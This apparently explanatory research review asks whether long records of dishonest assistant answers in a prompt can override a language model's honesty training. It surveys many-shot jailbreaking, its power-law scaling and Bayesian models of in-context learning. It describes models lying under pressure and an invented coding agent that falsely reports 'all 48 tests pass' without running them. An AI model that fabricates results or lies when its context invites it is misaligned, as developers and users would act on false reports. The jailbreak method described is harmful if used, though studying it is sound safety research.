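# Can a long record of dishonest answers override a language model's honesty training?

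## What counts as a dishonest demonstration, and what is trained honesty?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train their models on huge amounts of writing, then train them further to answer as a helpful and honest assistant. But a model also picks up patterns from the text it is given, and the assistant in that text may be dishonest. If a conversation already contains fifty answers in which an assistant lied, those answers make another lie more likely, while the honesty training makes a truthful answer more likely.

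### What the model reads

Models handle text in tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, describes as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. The context is all the text a model reads before it answers, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, tool output and notes retrieved from storage. Its maximum length is the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the window to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. The largest windows of Anthropic's models hold a million tokens. If a short question and its answer take a hundred tokens, ten thousand exchanges fit in that window, so there is easily room for a very long record of lies.

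A chat model reads its context as a list of messages, each with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Elsewhere, "system" often covers the developer's instructions too. Assistant messages hold the model's replies, and tool messages hold the results of programs the model has called, such as a web search. The application, not the model, sets these roles.

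A model's only memory of a conversation is the text it receives with each request. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless by default, so the application must resend the whole history each time. Developers can include assistant messages they wrote themselves, which Anthropic calls synthetic assistant messages, and OpenAI allows this too. These messages have the same label as those written by the model, such as Anthropic's Claude. Researchers call text that someone else has placed in the assistant's turns a prefill.

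A language model can learn a pattern from its context alone, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the context holds the lines "tall: short", "early: late" and "cold: hot", followed by "wet:", a capable model will answer "dry" without being told to give opposites. Each worked example is called a shot, and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds of them.

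A dishonest demonstration is an item in the context that shows an assistant lying, flattering or inventing things. For example, the context might contain the lines "The capital of France is Toronto", "The capital of Japan is Lima" and "The capital of Egypt is Oslo", followed by "The capital of Italy is", which the model has to complete. It can give the true answer or continue the pattern. This example is ambiguous, because the wrong answers could equally come from an assistant that is ignorant or playing a game of silly answers. A model that adds a fourth wrong city may be continuing the dishonesty, the ignorance or the game.

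Examples in a prompt can also make a model more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of getting the truth from Claude models that lied in certain situations, some because the researchers had trained them to. The best method that used only the prompt was to fill the context with 128 sample answers to questions about deceptive goals.

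### Lies, mistakes, flattery and invention

An assistant can be wrong without being dishonest. Like most of the field, *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) treats a model as honest if it states what it believes, and as truthful if it states what is objectively true. Whether a program has beliefs in the human sense is open to dispute, but a working definition is enough to run tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

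Ren and colleagues then tested whether models contradict themselves under pressure. Each of their 1,500 test cases pairs neutral questions about a fact with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. One prompt casts the model as a campaign staffer on the phone with a voter. They counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the neutral one, and an inaccuracy when the neutral answer was false. Among the ten models in their main ranking, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, and the pressure came from a single prompt rather than a long record of lies. Still, it would clearly be a mistake to infer a model's honesty from its accuracy on factual questions.

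Under the simplest definition, from Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, a model lies when it generates a statement that it believes to be false. This doesn't require intent to deceive. A model that answers "Toronto" because the user asked for a wrong answer has lied by this definition, though it has fooled nobody. The model doesn't even have to recognize the falsehood as it writes, as long as it generally knows that the statement is false.

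Take one question, the year in which the *Titanic* sank, and run it through the cases. The correct answer is 1912.

| Case | What the model represents as true | What it answers | A lie in Wang and colleagues' sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 1911, learned wrongly in training | "1911" | No |
| Plain lie | 1912 | "1911" | Yes |
| Sycophancy | 1912, but the user has insisted on 1911 | "You're right, it was 1911" | Yes |
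| Fabrication | 1912, with no source to hand | "1912, see page 212 of the inquiry report", with an invented page number | Only if the model represents the reference as made up |

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. It often involves a lie, but not always. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant that only praises a haiku without the traditional syllable count breaks the company's rule against sycophancy, even if all the praise is defensible. Fabrication is presenting invented facts, sources or results as real. It is often hard to tell what the model believes in these cases, because it may have no stored fact to contradict. *Alignment for Honesty* hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. If so, many apparent mistakes are fabrications.

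Other definitions would sort the cases differently. Ren and colleagues' formal definition requires an intent that the listener accept the statement. *Truthful AI* (2021) does not require belief and defines a lie as a false statement selected strategically for the speaker's benefit. A model might give a false answer only because the last two hundred answers were false, and gain nothing by it. That answer would hardly count as a lie under *Truthful AI* and might not count under Ren and colleagues' definition, but it is a lie under Wang and colleagues' definition if the model represents the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' definition is the most useful of the three for studying dishonest records because it depends only on what the model represents, which researchers can at least try to measure.

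Dishonesty is harder to measure inside a long record of lies than in a short test. The obvious method is to ask the same question in a fresh context and compare the answers, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, neither of them the "real" one. Two hundred confident falsehoods could plausibly shift what a model represents as true. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer the model new evidence for this reason. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) uses true-or-false statements that are easy for a small model, and treats accuracy well below chance as the sign of dishonesty. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must first work out the truth and then reverse it.

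### How training instils honesty

Trained honesty is a model's learned tendency to say what it represents as true and to admit what it does not know. Developers produce it mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

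Anthropic's published "constitution" for Claude says the model should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even with white lies. Anthropic uses the text in training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. The constitution exempts statements that both sides understand as a performance, so Claude can say false things without being dishonest when a user asks it to play a liar. Wang and colleagues would count some of these statements as lies. This difference within a single company affects whether a model that continues a dishonest record counts as lying or acting.

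In Wang and colleagues' five test settings, fine-tuning on honest answers to unrelated prompts raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. This is a large gain, and although 52% is far from reliable, these models were picked or built to lie. Part of the training data deals with lies that have already been told. In one example, an assistant instructed to play down faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal wear. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the model is trained to reply that it was not, and that the fault may be dangerous.

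Training can also go wrong. In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained models to please an automated judge that the researchers had deliberately made wrong about fruit. The models learned to give false answers about fruit. Some kept contradicting the passage they were given even when the researchers reversed it, which suggests they were tracking the truth and inverting it. When asked "Are you sure?", one model replied that apples are "definitely square", although nobody had trained it to stand by its answers. Real graders also make systematic errors, though less absurd ones, and a model can learn those errors along with honesty.

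Under OpenAI's written rules for its models, even fifty earlier lies in the context do not permit a model to lie again. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, so a hint is not enough. Earlier assistant messages carry no authority and should not affect how a model interprets higher-ranking principles. The duty to express uncertainty, the other half of trained honesty, has weaker protection because it is among the guidelines that cues in the context may override. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully match these rules.

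### How dishonest demonstrations get in

The most direct way to give a model a dishonest demonstration is a planted turn, in which a developer or an attacker writes dishonest assistant messages and sends them to the model as conversation history. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method to attack a model, filling the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

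False answers can enter a model's context without anyone planting them. If a model gives a false answer under pressure, that answer stays in its context at every later turn because the application keeps resending the history. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, so a recent run of false answers could well outlast an honest beginning. The false answers may also come from another model. An application can switch models partway through a conversation, say to a cheaper one, and send the new model the earlier model's turns under the same assistant label.

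Dishonest demonstrations can also come from documents, such as an old chat log that a user pastes in or a page of chat logs that a search tool returns. OpenAI denies authority to quoted text and tool output, which is a sensible defence against hidden commands, but a demonstration contains no command and works, if at all, by example. The last source is retrieved memory. At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads up to 200 lines of notes that Claude kept from earlier sessions, so a false note can persist after the conversation that produced it.

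These routes differ in where a piece of context came from. A model might reasonably rely on some sources more than others, but it might also fail to tell them apart.

### The agent that never ran the tests

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps, to repair a billing program and run its tests after every change. The agent edits a file and reports, "Rounding error fixed. All 48 tests pass." It edits a second file and reports, "Currency conversion repaired. All 48 tests pass." After the third edit it writes, "Refunds work again, test suite green." The context contains tool messages for the three edits but none for a test run. The developer then writes, "I'm about to release this. Send me a status report, including what you tested."

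An honest report would read something like, "I changed three files. I told you three times that the tests passed, but there is no test run in this session. Please hold the release until I have run them." The easy continuation is, "All three fixes are in and all 48 tests pass." OpenAI's rules support the honest report, since they require a model to be forthright about its actions, and to stop and alert a human if it has broken its instructions.

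The three earlier reports are fabrications because they present invented results as real. The new report is harder to classify because the model has no memory of skipping the tests and can only compare the claims in the assistant messages with the tool messages around them. If it accepts the claims without checking them, its summary is a careless mistake. If it registers that no test ran and writes "all 48 tests pass" anyway, it is lying. Either way, the developer would read the same sentence and release untested software.

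Training makes the agent more likely to admit that it never ran the tests, but its record of three false reports makes a fourth more likely. Which influence is stronger, and would that change if the agent had made three hundred false reports instead of three?

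## What did many-shot jailbreaking show, and how far does it carry over to honesty?

The best measurements of how a growing number of bad examples affects a model come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that the leading models of 2023 complied with harmful requests when the context contained enough invented exchanges. This result would apply directly to the coding agent with three hundred false reports if lying works like the misconduct in those experiments, but that is far from obvious.

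### How the attack worked

Over the course of 2023, the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, which gave attackers room for hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues generated their examples with a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harmful answers. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added a new question at the end and sent everything as one prompt. The plain form of the attack required the developer interface, because chat sites such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

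Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, and they covered three kinds of misconduct. The first was answering malicious requests. The second was giving the malign answer to yes-or-no personality questions, for example about psychopathy. The third was insulting a user who had asked something harmless. For the malicious requests, an automated classifier decided whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. The share of harmful replies rose as follows:

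| Examples in the context | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues write that the attack fails completely at 5 shots and works consistently at 256, but "consistently" is somewhat too strong. Their tabulated rates stop at 205 shots, where Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful reply to most of the violent or hateful requests. The rates were still rising at that point, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

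Other kinds of misconduct took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. After about 128 examples, all five models compared (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the psychopathic answer to the psychopathy questions almost every time. Some members of the team also repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack.

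On the same model, it took about 8 examples to reach a 50% rate for insults and about 128 for deceptive material, while violent or hateful requests had still not reached that rate at 205. It would be a mistake to apply any one of these figures to lies.

### Which examples worked, and on which models

The examples did not have to match the final question. When the final request came from the deceptive category, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as deceptive examples, but examples drawn only from the discriminatory category failed. Anil and colleagues concluded that variety matters, and suggested that a sufficiently long and varied set of examples might work as a universal jailbreak. In most categories, mismatched examples worked less well than matching ones, but adding more still strengthened the attack.

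The attack still worked when the researchers changed the format of the examples. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change affected how well the attack worked with few examples, but adding more strengthened it at about the same rate. If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used the standard one. This matters for dishonest records because many of them would reach a model as a pasted log or a retrieved document rather than as its own earlier turns. However, the format test used insults, so its results are only suggestive for lies.

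Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones learned faster from the examples in their context, which made them easier to jailbreak. This is unsurprising, since picking up patterns from context is part of what makes a large model useful, but it means we shouldn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

### The power law

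Counting harmful replies is a crude measure when a model almost never gives one. If a model's chance of complying rose a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 500 questions would probably still record zero harmful replies. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. They expressed it as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. Zero nats means certainty, and higher values mean the answer is less likely.

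Averaged over many questions, the results followed a simple formula:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful answer, n is the number of examples in the context, and E denotes the average. The other three symbols describe the model and the task:

- C is the intercept, the model's resistance at the start. If K is zero, C is the negative log-likelihood after a single example.
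- α is the exponent, which determines how fast added examples wear that resistance down.
- K is a floor. However many examples the attacker adds, the negative log-likelihood never falls below it.

If K is zero, plotting the formula on two logarithmic axes gives a straight line that starts at C and falls with slope α.

Suppose that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. These invented values make the arithmetic easy, because multiplying by n^−0.5 is the same as dividing by the square root of n.

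| Examples (n) | Negative log-likelihood | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 nats | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 nats | 14% |
| 64 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 nats | 61% |

The negative log-likelihood halves each time the number of examples quadruples. The first fifteen added examples lower it by six nats and the last 192 by only half a nat, but those 192 still raise the probability from 37% to 61%.

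Now suppose that the developer doubles C to 16 through better training. With 64 examples, the model is at 2 nats instead of 1, which makes the attack much weaker. But the attacker can get back to 1 nat by using 256 examples, four times as many. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number of examples by 2^(1/α), so with an exponent of 0.25 the attacker would need sixteen times as many. An exponent of zero would stop the attack, since the examples would then have no effect. A high floor K would also help, because with K = 1 the matching probability could never exceed 37%. In the original experiments, further training mostly raised C and left α unchanged, although later fine-tuning by other researchers flattened the curve.

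One limit of the law is that it describes an average of log-probabilities. The corresponding probabilities are therefore geometric means, which a few questions that rarely get the bad answer can pull down sharply. If a model gives the bad answer with probability 90% on one question and 0.1% on another, it misbehaves 45% of the time on average, but the geometric mean is only 3%.

The formula also describes the probability of an answer's exact wording, which makes little difference when the answer is "yes" or "no". For the malicious requests, where a reply runs to many sentences, the negative log-likelihood was still in the hundreds of nats at 64 examples, which means a probability near zero. By then Claude 2.0 was complying with between 14% and 37% of those requests in its own words. The formula is therefore useful for telling whether examples are having an effect, but it is a poor guide to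 how often a model will misbehave when it writes freely.

The formula breaks down when there are no examples, because n^(−α) is then infinite. Anil and colleagues proposed a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which starts at the finite value C + K and bends downwards once n approaches the constant n_c. It fitted their data better when there were few examples. A model might therefore change little over the first several bad examples and then decline steadily, so a short test could easily miss the effect.

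Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tested up to 48 examples, about as many as the model's context window of 8,192 tokens could reliably hold. The model was highly susceptible to attacks with 48 examples, while attacks with 4 generally failed. The replication wasn't fully independent, since Panickssery had worked on the original paper and the insults came from that paper's data. It also tested the same kinds of misconduct, harmful answers and insults, and did not test lying.

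### Why the law might extend to lies

The main reason to expect the same pattern for lies is that the law also holds for harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0's base model on six ordinary question sets, covering logic, trivia and common sense, and found similar curves. A base model has had only the first stage of training, so it has no safety training to overcome. They took the similarity as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If a model can learn almost any pattern from examples in its prompt, it can presumably learn to give false answers.

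However, the misconduct in these experiments was not lying. Claude 2.0's rate in the "deceptive" category was 73% at 205 examples, but that category covers requests for help with deceiving other people, such as spreading disinformation, writing fake reviews or promoting pyramid schemes. A model that explains how to run a disinformation campaign is doing something harmful, but what it tells the user may be accurate. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so such an answer need not contain a lie.

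The answers to the personality questions come slightly closer to lying, because a model that claims to have no concern for others may be misreporting its own character. But the experiments did not establish what the models represented as true about themselves, so we can't call these answers lies either.

One of the six ordinary question sets was TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its power-law curve probably shows examples making correct answers more likely, rather than false ones. Anil and colleagues do not say whether the answers in the examples were true or false, but they present the curve as a measure of how well the model learns a task, which suggests the answers were true. Either way, they ran this test on the base model, so it could not show examples overriding honesty training.

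Model size also affected the TruthfulQA results differently from the jailbreak results. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single exponent fitted all sizes, and size affected only the constant term. Larger models were better at the task, but they didn't learn faster from the examples. The finding that larger models learn bad conduct faster may therefore not hold for questions of fact. Anil and colleagues mention another reason for caution, an earlier finding by Freeman and colleagues that learning from many examples works differently when the examples contain incorrect facts.

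Only a direct test would settle whether lies are harder to induce than harmful answers. They plausibly are, because a malicious request already creates a conflict between the training to be helpful, which favours answering, and the training to be harmless, which favours refusing. The examples only have to strengthen one side. There is no such conflict when someone asks for the capital of Italy, since the training to be helpful, the training to be honest and nearly everything the model has read all favour "Rome". This suggests a high C for lies. But the same reasoning implies that insults should be hard to induce when someone asks about Cantonese opera, since insulting them is neither helpful nor harmless, and Claude 2.0 gave that sort of answer more than half the time after about 8 examples.

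t would take a direct test to settle the matter.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would first establish what the model represents as true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this by removing the pressure to deceive, much as Ren and colleagues did, and add that as little else as possible should change. For a dishonest record, this would mean keeping every earlier question and replacing the false answers with true ones. If the model answers "Rome" after the true answers and "Lima" after the false ones, the record caused the change.

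The researchers would next vary the number of false answers, say from 0 to 256, and record the probability of a false reply at each step. They should add up the probabilities of all the false replies, or offer a choice between one true answer and one false one, because a question like "What is the capital of Italy?" has thousands of wrong answers. Suppose a model is certain to lie and equally likely to name any of twenty wrong cities. Each city then has a probability of 5%, or a negative log-probability of about 3 nats. The curve for any one city would flatten at K = 3, which would look like resistance even though the model lied every time.

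A test of honesty also needs a comparison record of true answers, with the same questions and the same length, to separate the effect of the lies from the effect of the length. Safe conduct can decline over a long conversation for several reasons. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to a depth of 101 and found that safe responses kept getting rarer. In one result, they fell from nearly all responses at the start to about 45% by depth 11. An assistant that has begun to accommodate a harmful aim may well be following its own earlier replies, but the researchers caution that the accumulated context may not be the only cause. These conversations also tested safety rather than honesty, and the user pushed for harmful help throughout.

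Testing only one reply per question would also understate the risk. Ren and colleagues also ran the same pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. Every model did significantly worse on this measure than on their main one. If a record of false answers raised the chance of a lie to only 5% per reply, and the replies were independent, the chance of at least one lie in ten replies would be about 40%.

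### The nearest published tests

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that combines these elements and fits a power law to the results, though some studies include parts of such a test.

Hollinsworth and colleagues needed examples of lies to train a lie detector. Because models rarely deceive spontaneously, one of their methods was to write a long conversation in which the assistant behaved disreputably and have a model write the final turn. They report that the model often lied. This recent result is direct evidence that a bad record can produce lies. But they did not measure how the rate of lying grows with the length of the record, and disreputable behaviour includes more than lying.

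Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the reverse experiment in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They studied Chinese Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to have the knowledge. The researchers put 16 truthful answers that the same model had given to TruthfulQA questions in the context. This was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers on the censored subjects. An honest record can evidently weaken trained dishonesty, even when its examples are unrelated to the question.

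Adding more than 16 examples did not necessarily help, though. This is only weak evidence against a law under which every added example has some effect, because the researchers tuned their methods on only ten questions and scored whole answers instead of measuring probabilities.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match. The researchers turned TruthfulQA into a choice between two answers, then had models answer questions after seeing ten earlier questions and answers, with varying proportions of true and false answers. Average truthfulness hardly changed for any of the models they tested, but GPT-4 became much less consistent when most of the earlier answers were false.

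With longer records of false answers, GPT-4 began to imitate them, while GPT-3.5 and an older model, davinci, did not. On a similar test of harmful answers, again with ten earlier exchanges, GPT-4 was unaffected but davinci followed the examples. So a model's resistance to harmful examples may be a poor guide to its resistance to false ones.

Ward and colleagues did not fit a power law. They also did not check what each model believed, so some of GPT-4's false answers could have been misconceptions. But misconceptions alone are hard to square with the change in its answers as the record grew, since the questions were of the same kind throughout. Misconceptions would also be less of a problem today. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried 40 TruthfulQA questions on a recent Qwen model, it got 33 right and only 5 clearly wrong.

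Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was the only model capable enough to learn the pattern. This makes sense, because a model can recognize an insult from the wording alone, but it has to know that Toronto is not the capital of France before it can notice that the assistant keeps getting capitals wrong. If this explanation is correct, teaching models more facts will also make them better at recognizing, and therefore continuing, a pattern of lies.

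## Why would a model repeat answers it can recognise as false?

A language model can repeat answers it recognises as false because it is first trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of nineteen false answers is a twentieth. Recognising the pattern isn't enough to explain continuing it, since a person who hears a colleague get three capitals wrong will normally still get the fourth right.

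Researchers have explained this tendency in two ways. One explanation is that the model uses the context to infer who is speaking, and more false answers make it more probable that the text comes from a source that gives false answers. The other is that parts of the network find earlier answers and copy them. Both can be true, since some mechanism in the network has to carry out the inference. Most of the supporting experiments used wrong labels, unpleasant personalities or altered arithmetic, and none tested lies as such.

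### Inferring the speaker

Models learn from encyclopedias, but also from novels, parodies and propaganda. A question about vaccines will get different answers in each of these, so a model has to pick up clues about the source to predict text well. Honesty training makes the honest assistant the default source, but a record of lies is evidence that the text comes from a different one.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how this evidence adds up. Suppose that there are only two candidates, a dishonest speaker D and an honest speaker H. The theorem gives:

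P(D | record) = P(record | D) × P(D) / P(record)

The same formula holds for H. Dividing one by the other removes P(record). If each answer depends only on the speaker and not on the other answers, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its answers. This leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

The prior odds compare D with H before any answers come in. Each likelihood ratio is how many times more likely that answer is to come from D than from H.

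Suppose training has made an honest speaker a million times more probable than a dishonest one, and that a dishonest speaker is twice as likely as an honest one to give each false answer.

| False answers in the record | Odds, dishonest to honest | Probability of a dishonest speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
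| 25 | 34 to 1 | 97% |

If each false answer doubles the odds that the speaker is dishonest, twenty are enough to overcome odds of a million to one in favour of an honest speaker, because 2 multiplied by itself twenty times is slightly more than a million. The change is abrupt. A test that stopped at ten false answers would find almost nothing wrong, because the probability of a dishonest speaker would still be only about 0.1%. After twenty-five false answers, it would be about 97%.

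Suppose the starting odds are a million to one against the dishonest speaker, and each false answer is twice as likely to come from that speaker as from the honest one. About 20 false answers would then bring the odds to even. Training that cut the ratio from 2 to 1.1 would raise that number to about 145. Training that left the ratio at 2 but lengthened the starting odds to a trillion to one would raise it only to about 40.

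### True answers among the false

Most real records are mixed, and each true answer lowers the odds that the speaker is a liar. How much it lowers them depends on the kind of liar. Suppose an honest speaker gives a false answer 5% of the time, through ignorance, and a habitual liar does so 90% of the time. A false answer then multiplies the odds by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), and a true answer divides them by 9.5 (0.95 divided by 0.10), so it takes about four true answers to cancel three false ones. Five false answers in a row would overcome the million-to-one prior, but ten false answers alternating with ten true ones would still leave the honest speaker favoured by about 1,700 to one. It would take 22 such pairs to make the liar more likely.

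An occasional liar, who gives false answers half the time, is harder to rule out. A false answer now multiplies the odds by 10, but a true answer only divides them by 1.9, because an occasional liar also gives true answers half the time. Nine pairs of one false and one true answer are enough to make the occasional liar the more likely explanation. Scattering honest turns through a dishonest record should therefore work well against the idea that the assistant always lies, but rather poorly against the idea that it sometimes lies.

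By these figures, an ideal reasoner would stop believing that the speaker is honest after five plain lies in a row. Claude 2.0 needed far more examples than that before it usually complied with malicious requests, so either the prior was much stronger than a million to one or the model updated less on each example than an ideal reasoner would.

### Fitting the Bayesian curve to models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula and tested it. They had the model infer a task instead of a speaker, but the mathematics is the same. With two candidates, the probability of another example like those in the context is:

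P(next) = [ρ₁·p₁^(sn+1) + ρ₂·p₂^(sn+1)] / [ρ₁·p₁^(sn) + ρ₂·p₂^(sn)]

Here n is the number of examples, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the pattern in the examples and of the alternative. An example of this kind has probability p₁ if the pattern holds and p₂ if the alternative holds. The parameter s is the fraction of a full update that each example produces. (Arora and colleagues write it as K, which is already used for the floor in the power law.) The formula is an average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by the updated probabilities of the pattern and the alternative.

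For the habitual liar, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05 in this formula. If s is 0.24, each false answer multiplies the odds by 18^0.24, or about 2, instead of by 18. A model could therefore be slow to react to blatant lies because it gives each one only about a quarter of its full weight as evidence.

For the main test, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The training text came from five artificial random processes, each with its own statistical patterns. All five were equally common, so the researchers knew the true prior. They then showed the models examples from one process and measured how well the models predicted the next example.

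Four formulas, including the power law, fitted the full curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest, a simplified version of the Bayesian formula, with fewer free parameters, had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. The priors it recovered were also roughly equal, as they should have been. The full version of the Bayesian formula had the highest error, 0.182.

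Most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on seven real chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

### Suppressed behaviour comes back

The Bayesian formula is more useful for separating two possible effects of training. Training could make a behaviour less probable at the outset, which lowers ρ₁, or damage the model's ability to produce it, which lowers p₁. Only lowering p₁ would stop a long enough record from bringing the behaviour back.

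Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on text from just one of the five processes to suppress the other four. Modest amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors sharply but left the models' knowledge of the suppressed processes largely intact, so examples could still revive them. Heavier fine-tuning eventually reduced that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

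They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. It changed more of what the models knew, so training can evidently change more than the prior. But it damaged the favoured process as well as the suppressed ones, and all the formulas then fitted less well.

In the same comparison on a real model, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior than the base version for harmful answers and for three undesirable personalities, but with enough examples the inferred probability of the bad pattern still climbed until it levelled off. Anil and colleagues likewise found that further training mostly raised the starting resistance. Arora and colleagues suggest that the amount of instruction training may be too small, compared with the original training, to do more.

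If honesty training works the same way, it makes lying an unlikely starting assumption but leaves the model fully able to lie. This is plausible, since a model must be able to write dialogue for liars in fiction. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models and did not test lies.

### Where the two curves disagree

A Bayesian curve and a power law can agree at one point and differ widely elsewhere. The table uses invented values for both, comparing the habitual-liar example, at a ratio of 2 per false answer, with a power law that has an intercept of 3 nats, an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

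| False answers in the record | Chance of another, Bayesian | Chance of another, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% |
| 30 | 90% | 58% |
| 100 | 90% | 74% |

The power law predicts that the first few false answers reduce honesty the most, so a short test would reveal the problem. A short test would be falsely reassuring under the Bayesian curve, which predicts little change at first but a collapse in honesty within about fifteen answers. The Bayesian curve also has a definite value when there are no examples, unlike the plain power law, and it reaches its maximum quickly instead of rising slowly.

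An averaged curve may not show which account is right. The model might switch abruptly to a false answer on every question, but after ten earlier false answers on some questions and a hundred on others. The average over all questions would then rise gradually. Researchers would need to look at individual questions to tell whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the two laws. They kept the Bayesian odds but assumed that each new example adds less evidence than the one before, at a rate taken from the power law:

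log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α is the discount. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the plain Bayesian rule. With a million-to-one prior and γ equal to the logarithm of 2, it takes 20 false answers to reach even odds without a discount, about 72 if α is 0.3, and about 400 if α is 0.5. Some discount is reasonable, since fifty false answers from the same script are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose this discount to match curves others had observed, rather than deriving it from first principles.

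They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of an assistant giving yes-or-no answers that fitted a personality such as psychopathy or narcissism. They also steered the model, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, so it acts like a change in the prior.

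The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour and 0.97 with the number of examples needed for the personality to take over. These predictions were for steering strengths left out of the fitting, so they don't show that we can predict the effect of a much longer record from a short one. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, began to match the personality after only a few examples.

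Steering the model against a personality meant that it took a longer record for the model to adopt that personality, but did not prevent it from doing so. With the longest records, the model gave the matching answer almost every time, at every steering strength in the range where steering worked predictably. A long record of dishonest answers might overwhelm a stronger prior for honesty in the same way, although Bigelow and colleagues did not test false statements of fact.

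### Heads that copy

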